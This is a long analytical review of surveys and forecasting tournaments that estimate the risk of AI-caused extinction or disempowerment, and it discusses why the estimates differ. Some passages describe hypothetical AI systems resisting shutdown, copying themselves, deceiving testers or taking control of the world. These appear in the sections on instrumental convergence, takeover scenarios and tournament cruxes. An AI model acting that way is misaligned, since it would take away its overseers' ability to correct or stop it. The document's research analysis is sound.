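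The interviews show that people who have thought about automated research, including some who build the systems, often consider it dangerous. Field (2026) goes further in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writing that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job more than any other. Only eleven of the participants worked or had worked at a frontier company, too few to represent the staff of those companies.

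Academics were also more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more, since they use systems that outsiders have not seen. They may also be more inclined to believe in rapid progress, either because that belief led them to join or because their colleagues believe in it and the value of their shares depends on it. The nine academics, five of them PhD students, were all chosen for their interest in related subjects. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right, and the difference might be smaller in a larger sample.

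### Familiarity with the arguments

In a 2025 survey of 111 experts, Field examined why they disagree. Their views fell into two clusters, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others seeing it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

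Far fewer knew the arguments behind that concern. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, a system meant to cure a disease and a system meant to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Instrumental convergence is one of the main arguments for expecting a capable system to resist human control even if nobody designed it to. The experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this one.

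Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. That makes sense if people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. But concern could easily lead to familiarity instead, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject than people who think it is science fiction. People may also pick up both the vocabulary and the risk estimates by spending time with others who take AI risk seriously. A one-off survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

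The AI Impacts data are slight evidence against a strong effect of familiarity with the safety literature, because respondents who had thought little about the impacts of AI still gave a median of 5%, and many of them had presumably never heard of instrumental convergence. However, how much someone has thought about AI's impacts is only a rough measure of how well they know that literature, so Field's result could still hold for the arguments he asked about.

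### Earlier surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first surveys to ask AI researchers about existential catastrophe. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied (31%). They asked nearly the same five-outcome question that AI Impacts later used, but labelled the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 18%, but the four groups gave very different answers:

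| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |

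Everyone answered the same question, so wording can't explain why one group's mean was four times another's. Attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence already took the idea seriously and were the most likely to reply. They supplied 42% of the answers and raised the overall mean. That mean of 18% therefore reflects whom Müller and Bostrom invited as much as what AI researchers thought.

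The most-cited authors are the group most like the AI Impacts respondents, and their mean of 8% is close to the 9% AI Impacts got from its version of the question in both 2016 and 2023. The match could be partly luck, since the group had only 29 people. It is still the closest thing to a replication in any of these surveys, because a different team asked almost the same question.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, with a response rate of about 17%. All had a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences AI Impacts used for its first two waves. Of these, 68% wanted more priority for AI safety, compared with 49% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 70% in its 2023 survey. This suggests that most of the increase happened before 2020 and so cannot have been a reaction to ChatGPT. Zhang and her co-author Allan Dafoe had also worked on the 2016 survey,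 so their result is not fully independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the increase was a quirk of one wave.

In the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They received 480 responses and reached about 5% of their target group of active authors. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

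Improve the News ran the result under the headline *36% of Researchers Fear 'Nuclear Level' AI Catastrophe*, which overstates what the researchers agreed to. A person can think a disaster plausible without expecting or fearing it. "Plausible" also has no fixed numerical meaning, so two respondents who both put the risk at 1% might have answered differently. The question included disasters short of extinction, since many people would probably survive a nuclear war. But it covered only catastrophes that result from decisions by AI systems, which may exclude an attack by a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon.

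Nearly three quarters of the same respondents thought automation could bring about revolutionary changes in society, and a sizeable minority thought their field might devastate the world. These specialists were surveyed before the current generation of AI systems.

### Comparing the results

| Survey | Population | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey in Sandle, reported November 2026 | AI researchers | – | Pace of frontier development | More than half for slowing or stopping |
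| Field and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers interested in automated AI research, about half from frontier companies or formerly so | 14% | Interview about risks | 20 of 25 put automated research among the most severe and urgent |
| Field, 2025 | AI experts | – | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4% | Greatest worry, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
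| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Language-technology researchers | About 5% | Is a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible? | 36% agreed |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 17% | Priority of AI safety | 68% wanted more |
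| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups, two of them conference audiences | 31% | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Mean 18% |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from differences in the questions, and the percentages would look just as contradictory if every team had surveyed the same people. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe is a very weak claim. Calling a catastrophe plausible is somewhat stronger, and naming extinction as one's single greatest worry is much stronger. The same researcher could agree with the first two, name a different greatest worry, and answer 5% when asked for a probability.

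Recruitment explains much of the remaining difference. Field and colleagues recruited people interested in self-improving AI, while O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to anyone with a recent AI preprint, so we should expect the two groups to have had very different levels of concern before they were asked anything. Müller and Bostrom's results give some idea of how large such an effect can be.

The division between company researchers and academics is harder to attribute to study design, because both groups had the same interview. It also seems to conflict with the AI Impacts survey, in which industry and academic researchers had the same median estimate of 5%. One possible reason is that "industry" in that survey included every company that publishes AI research, so the staff of a few frontier companies would barely affect the industry median. Another is that the disagreement in the interviews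 was about how fast AI will improve. An academic who expects slow progress and a company scientist who expects explosive progress could still give the same probability of extinction if the academic is less confident that anyone will manage to control the resulting AI.

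## Surveys of people who work on AI safety and existential risk

In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The safety leaders' 25% median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 comes from this survey. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to make their answers public, and their mean estimate was 34%.

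### The 2026 Summit survey

The lowest answer was 5%, equal to the AI Impacts median, and the highest was 95%. The middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but a second group gave 50% or more, including nine people (15% of respondents) who put the risk at 70% or higher. Those nine answers account for at least 10.7 percentage points of the 34% mean.

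The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. People who expected AGI sooner tended to put the risk higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected timing account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong slightly more than 5% of the time.

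The 2100 deadline may help explain why the link is so weak. Every respondent's date for AGI was 2045 or earlier, so nearly all of them presumably thought AGI very likely to arrive by 2100. If so, they must disagree mostly about how dangerous it would be. An earlier arrival could still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare.

Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. Besides the two mentioned earlier, one counted only futures in which humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, which excludes a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares those values. Another thought full extinction fairly hard to cause, found permanent disempowerment hard to define, and wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today. A third expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and could not see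 how people would keep control of something so much more capable than they are. The median for literal extinction would almost certainly be below 25%, but the survey can't show how far below.

### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger ran a comparable survey in May 2021 while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied. Most of those he invited studied long-term AI issues at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI or Open Philanthropy, and a few had recently left OpenAI.

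Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for a specified reason. The median answer was 20% (mean 30%) for too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another answered 98% and 96%.

Bensinger told respondents to compare the real future with one in which humanity made an enormous research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI. Several people gave a lower answer to the question about too little research than to the one about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. They doubted that research alone would be enough, because the companies building AGI might ignore the results or apply them badly. One person answered 20% to the first question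 and 90% to the second.

"Drastically less" is also open to interpretation. Bensinger said afterwards that he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential as drastic, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for the loss of most of it. Neither question specified a time frame.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his research question, but only 11 of the 19 such respondents (58%) did. Researchers have also misjudged their colleagues' views on when AGI will arrive. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that most of about 125 alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did.

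### Which scenarios specialists find likely

In August 2020, a team asked specialists how a catastrophe would happen. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe how they invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (56%). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other":

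- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans possible or much worse.
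- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other." But individuals disagreed sharply. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the six options. Estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points.

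Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). The survey team asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is a low bar for expert judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* adds that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried somewhat more about hard optimisation problems.

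If the other scenarios are sound, refuting the hostile superintelligence scenario would leave most of the danger in place, because the total risk doesn't depend on any one scenario. But the disagreement also means that many colleagues who know the subject equally well are unconvinced by the argument a given specialist finds most convincing. "Other" is a particular problem because most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up for anyone to criticise.

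According to Astral Codex Ten, the same respondents gave a median estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, or about 5% within 50 years, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median rose to about 25% if people made no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. Specialists could therefore disagree about the risk partly because they disagree about how well their own field will do.

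### How much the employer matters

Bensinger and a team led by Clarke surveyed overlapping groups less than a year apart, but their results don't fit together well. Clarke's team asked about existential catastrophe due to AI, which could also result from misuse or war, and got a median of 10%. Bensinger asked only about catastrophe from AI systems that fail to do what people intended, and got a median of 30%. The median should have been higher for the Clarke team's question because it was broader.

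| Survey | Replies | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Conjecture, April 2023 | 23 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 80% | 71% |
| | | The same, from human inability to control AI | 70% | 59% |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intend | 30% | 40% |
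| | | Drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |

Part of the explanation is where the respondents worked. Bensinger broke down the results by employer in the discussion under his post *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. On the question about unintended behaviour, the median was 70% among people who named MIRI as their employer and 26% among those who named another organisation. On the research question, the medians were 80% and 10%. Only five respondents named MIRI, but they made up 19% of those who gave an employer, compared with 2% in the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

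Even without MIRI, though, Bensinger's median of 26% is more than twice the 10% that Clarke's team found. The answer formats may have contributed to the difference. Bensinger let people type any number, while Clarke's team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger also suggested that some respondents knew his views and may have leaned towards them.

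Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, gave a median probability of 70% to extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control, and 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse (Conjecture, 2023). Nobody answered below 10%. Because these are a few people who work together, their answers should count for little more than one or two independent opinions.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* had a larger sample. The think tank Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people in late 2022 and received 107 responses, including estimates of existential risk. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request.

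The rise in the medians from 10% in 2020 to 25% in 2026 is weak evidence that specialists have become more worried, because the results depend so much on who was invited. No team has published repeated estimates from the same specialists over those years.

### How selection can raise an estimate

People usually enter AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, which could make the median estimate among specialists much higher than among researchers in general. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 600 put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. The median is 2%. If each person's chance of moving into safety work equals their own estimate, then on average 12 people move from the least worried group, 30 from the middle group and 50 from the most worried. The median among these 92 specialists is 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

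There are more than enough worried people among ordinary AI researchers for this to happen. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 270 people, a tenth of respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. That is over four times the size of the Summit sample.

Selection continues after people join the field, because a researcher who studies the arguments and decides the risk is negligible has little reason to stay. Later surveys of specialists will probably miss that person. Berg and colleagues suggest that temperament may also help draw people to the field. They found that alignment researchers score higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, but they recruited nearly all their participants through one online forum, so the result may not hold for the whole profession.

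Career choice may not fully explain why AI safety specialists give higher risk estimates than other AI researchers. Many people would change careers over a 5% chance of losing humanity's entire future, so a person doesn't need to believe the risk is 25% to join the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI researchers may also underestimate the danger, because people who think AI is dangerous are less likely to choose a career building it. Even if career choice explained the whole gap, the lower estimate would not necessarily be more accurate.

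### The dispute over the Summit's guest list

Organisers also affect the sample when they choose whom to invite. A commenter on the Summit results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular cluster of ideas, linked to effective altruism and a few shared offices. The organisers had then recommended memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the views of "leaders and key thinkers". The commenter guessed that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

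An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with such views, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. The organiser also said the survey's main lesson was how widely attendees disagreed.

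A second critic thought this reply missed the point, because other groups also care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. This critic was more concerned about the word "leaders", since a meeting of this size mixes a few influential thinkers with many people with much less influence. The critic thought a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each group. One attendee estimated that about half of the five groups on the critic's list were decently represented. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

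The objection about the memos matters more for the survey's questions on where to direct resources than for the median risk estimate of 25%. Several popular memos argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, which could easily change a reader's priorities without much effect on their estimate of the total risk. The objection about the guest list is more serious, but it doesn't show that 25% is too high. The median would probably have been higher with more MIRI staff and lower with more academics.

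The organisers also acknowledge a bias from publishing only the answers of people who consented, though this is probably a smaller problem. If another twenty people had answered privately and all had given lower estimates than anyone in the published sample, the median of all the answers would still be between 14% and 25%. If all twenty had given higher estimates, it would be between 25% and 50%.

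### Separating expertise from selection

The case for listening to AI safety specialists about human extinction is mainly that they have examined the arguments more closely than anyone else. Cancer specialists also chose their field, and few people would discount their survival estimates for that reason. But they see what happens to their patients, whereas nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

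*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 63% of AI experts had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", while 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that such risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety group was tiny, and most of its members came from a single fellowship. They also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

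Specialists may also know arguments that outsiders can't read. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts because many of the field's ideas exist only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". This gives insiders an advantage, but it also means sceptics have had no chance to find any mistakes in those ideas.

The same problem arises with forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that people working on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have chosen that work because they expected early success, or they may have seen progress that others missed. Both explanations predict the same gap, so measuring it more precisely would not show which is right.

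Following individuals over time would better test whether specialists' estimates come mainly from study or from who chooses to enter the field. Researchers could record people's estimates before they knew the arguments, randomly select some for a long, paid period of study, and question everyone again years later, including those who left the field. If the main explanation is who enters, people would arrive with high estimates and study would change them little. The estimates of people who received the study period would diverge from everyone else's if study matters, even among those who began as sceptics.

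The existing evidence is only a rough substitute for such a test. Clarke and colleagues report that 69% of their respondents had lowered their probability for the hostile superintelligence scenario since joining the field. This suggests that specialists revise the views they joined with, although respondents were relying on memory and may have moved the probability to other scenarios. Field randomly assigned experts one of four short readings and found no clear change in their views, but each reading took under five minutes, so the result shows little about the effect of years of work. At the Harvard event, people who had read a great deal about AI risk did not arrive with noticeably higher estimates than those who had read little. This counts slightly against the idea that study raises estimates, but everyone there had chosen to attend.

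Even in a well-run study of this kind, researchers could mistake persuasion for expertise, because people who spend a year reading one side's best arguments may become more worried whether or not the arguments are right. Researchers would also need to score the participants' predictions about nearer events, such as whether the next generation of AI systems will resist correction or deceive their testers. If the reading raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction and also made these predictions more accurate, that would be good evidence that specialists know something other researchers do not.

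## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs the institute with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction and also made predictions about the next few years, so that the institute could later check whether the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about extinction.

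Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, trace the project to the summer of 2021. Toby Ord had recently published his own widely cited risk estimates in *The Precipice*, but Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey that had asked a large group about all the main risks at once.

### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 on an online platform, in four stages:

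1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from every field. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

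At every stage, participants had to explain their forecasts in writing. They all answered the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term events. The organisers spent about six months defining terms, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants voted for their teammates' most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts.

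For these bonuses it used a "proper scoring rule", meaning one under which people can expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score works this way. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *r*. Her expected score, where lower is better, is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

The expected score is smallest when *r* = *p*. If a forecaster believes the probability is 10%, her expected score is 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports 0%, and 0.13 if she reports 30%.

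Such a bonus would not work for questions about 2100, because few people would think harder for $10 payable in 78 years and nobody could collect it after extinction. The organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as a method that "challenges top forecasters to predict each other's judgments". On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score those predictions as soon as everyone had answered. The hope is that people trying to predict a well-informed group's answers will do best by working out the right answer.

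Karger has some evidence for this from an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast events that would soon be settled. A third had no financial incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say (reciprocal scoring). The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. But superforecasters already had a good record on questions like those, and nobody knows whether their median forecast for extinction is close to the truth. If they share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it.

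The reciprocal payments also covered only predictions about other people. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger says the institute's report mainly uses participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly. The payments could have improved those beliefs only by making participants think harder about the question.

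### Who the experts were

The institute approached people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on an online forum for effective altruists. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Attending one meetup is a weak tie to the existential-risk community, and the 42% covers experts in every field, not just AI. Still, the experts had too many links to that community to represent AI researchers in general.

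Karger accepts this, and told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample, perhaps younger than most readers would picture. He contrasts this sample with those of the AI Impacts surveys, which start from a defined list of authors. *The extinction tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

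Selection may also have worked in the other direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so those who did take part may have been more worried than the typical superforecaster.

### The estimates for AI

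Hadshar gives these medians for AI-caused disasters:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters. These figures are easy to confuse with those for AI, and Karger appears to do so at one point in his interview.

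Opinions within each group also varied. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the median for all superforecasters. The corresponding fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%. These subgroups had only five experts and 16 superforecasters, but some AI experts were evidently as unworried as a typical superforecaster. McCluskey was among the superforecasters more concerned about AI.

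The low estimates from these subgroups deserve extra weight if skill at predicting other people reflects good judgement generally. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. That advantage may come from familiarity, since superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

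People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological disasters. Karger suggests that some of them may think the world is fragile in general, may be pessimists, or may expect advanced AI to make the other dangers worse.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Experts expected AI to advance somewhat faster than superforecasters did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, against 2060 for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

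In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 supposing that AGI had arrived by 2070. This assumption raised the median estimate from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered the survey.) The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement must have been about how dangerous AGI would be.

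The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. A person who puts extinction at 1% given AGI by 2070, and at 0.225% overall, can give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance. Yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. These answers may not contradict each other, because the later survey defined AGI more demandingly, as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. A group's medians also need not be consistent in the way one person's beliefs should be. But for anyone who thinks AGI by 2070 is likely, 1% is a better starting point than 0.38% for estimating what superforecasters would say about the risk.

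Hadshar summarises the arguments from the team discussions. The less worried participants stressed that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down, and the rest of humanity would fight back. They also expected governments and companies to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants replied that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, and that a system might attack people to avoid being switched off. They added that it could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and that it would need to succeed only once.

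The argument about remote survivors is a strong reason to doubt extinction but has little bearing on disempowerment. A superforecaster could find it convincing, answer 0.38%, and still think AI is much more likely to take permanent control than to cause extinction. Comparing the XPT's medians directly with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey exaggerates the disagreement, because the survey's question included disempowerment and had no deadline.

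Superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously despite their low estimates. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when the institute asked them to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending, superforecasters' answers after the tournament gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. They may have thought that AI was neglected in 2022, but not that it was the greatest danger.

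### What the debate changed

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Karger doubts that argument caused much of this change. News about AI during those months may have reassured the experts, and the usual significance test assumes that forecasts are independent, although participants had been talking to each other. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, but he considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring persuasion.

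The format made persuasion difficult. Participants knew their teammates mostly by username and could wait more than a week for a reply to a comment. One later recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and finding other people's notes hard to follow. Karger, who read the discussions, thought some were excellent, while others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing. In one typical exchange, an expert cited Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion.

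McCluskey's main difficulty was that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype. One doubted that an AI system could ever understand causality, and McCluskey made headway with him by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, but the organisers wanted each person to cover at least 15 questions.

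### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another project, this time only on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious possibility. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all from the XPT. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

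Participants had eight weeks for reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several of the worried participants attributed their lower estimates to outside events. These figures don't represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general, because the institute chose people for their disagreement.

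Poor communication probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger also sees no sign that spending a thousand hours instead of dozens would have changed the outcome, although nobody has tried it.

The participants then looked for "cruxes", meaning questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the risk of extinction by 2100. For each of about 40 questions, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

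One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent sceptic's two possible future estimates must average out to the present one:

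0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%

So *x*, the estimate if no such finding appears, is about 0.09%. The sceptic would multiply the estimate by ten if the finding appeared, which is unlikely, and would otherwise barely change it. On average, the estimate would move by less than 0.02 percentage points. The worried participants would become less worried if 2030 came without such a finding, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

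The institute expected this crux to narrow the gap between the two groups more than any other, but only by about 5%. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, would narrow it even less. Several cruxes pointing the same way might have a larger effect, but the institute could not ask about every combination of 40 questions. People may also misjudge how they will react to evidence they have not yet seen.

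Both groups said they would respond most to a change of mind among their own peers, who were alignment researchers for the worried participants and superforecasters for the sceptics. Each group cared much less about what the other's peers would think. The worried group would also respond strongly to a war between major powers, which could speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would respond to evidence that some technology could kill everyone by 2100, or that an AI system had deliberately swung an election.

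The participants agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the risk at 30%, and the worried group at 40%, for a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population and very low well-being. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but hold back from using it widely, compared with 4% for the worried group.

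Many of these differences arose from how each group thinks about change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals extinct, and expected something similar if machines became much more capable than people. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

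One reader of the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that this last difference arises because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes a longer argument. Another reader thought this was probably right but did not help the worried group, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. That reader took the sceptics' not being persuaded as strong evidence against the worried group's case, because the sceptics had good forecasting records. Both points are reasonable, but a good record on one- or two-year questions is limited evidence that someone can recognise when a long trend is about to end.

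### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
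| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

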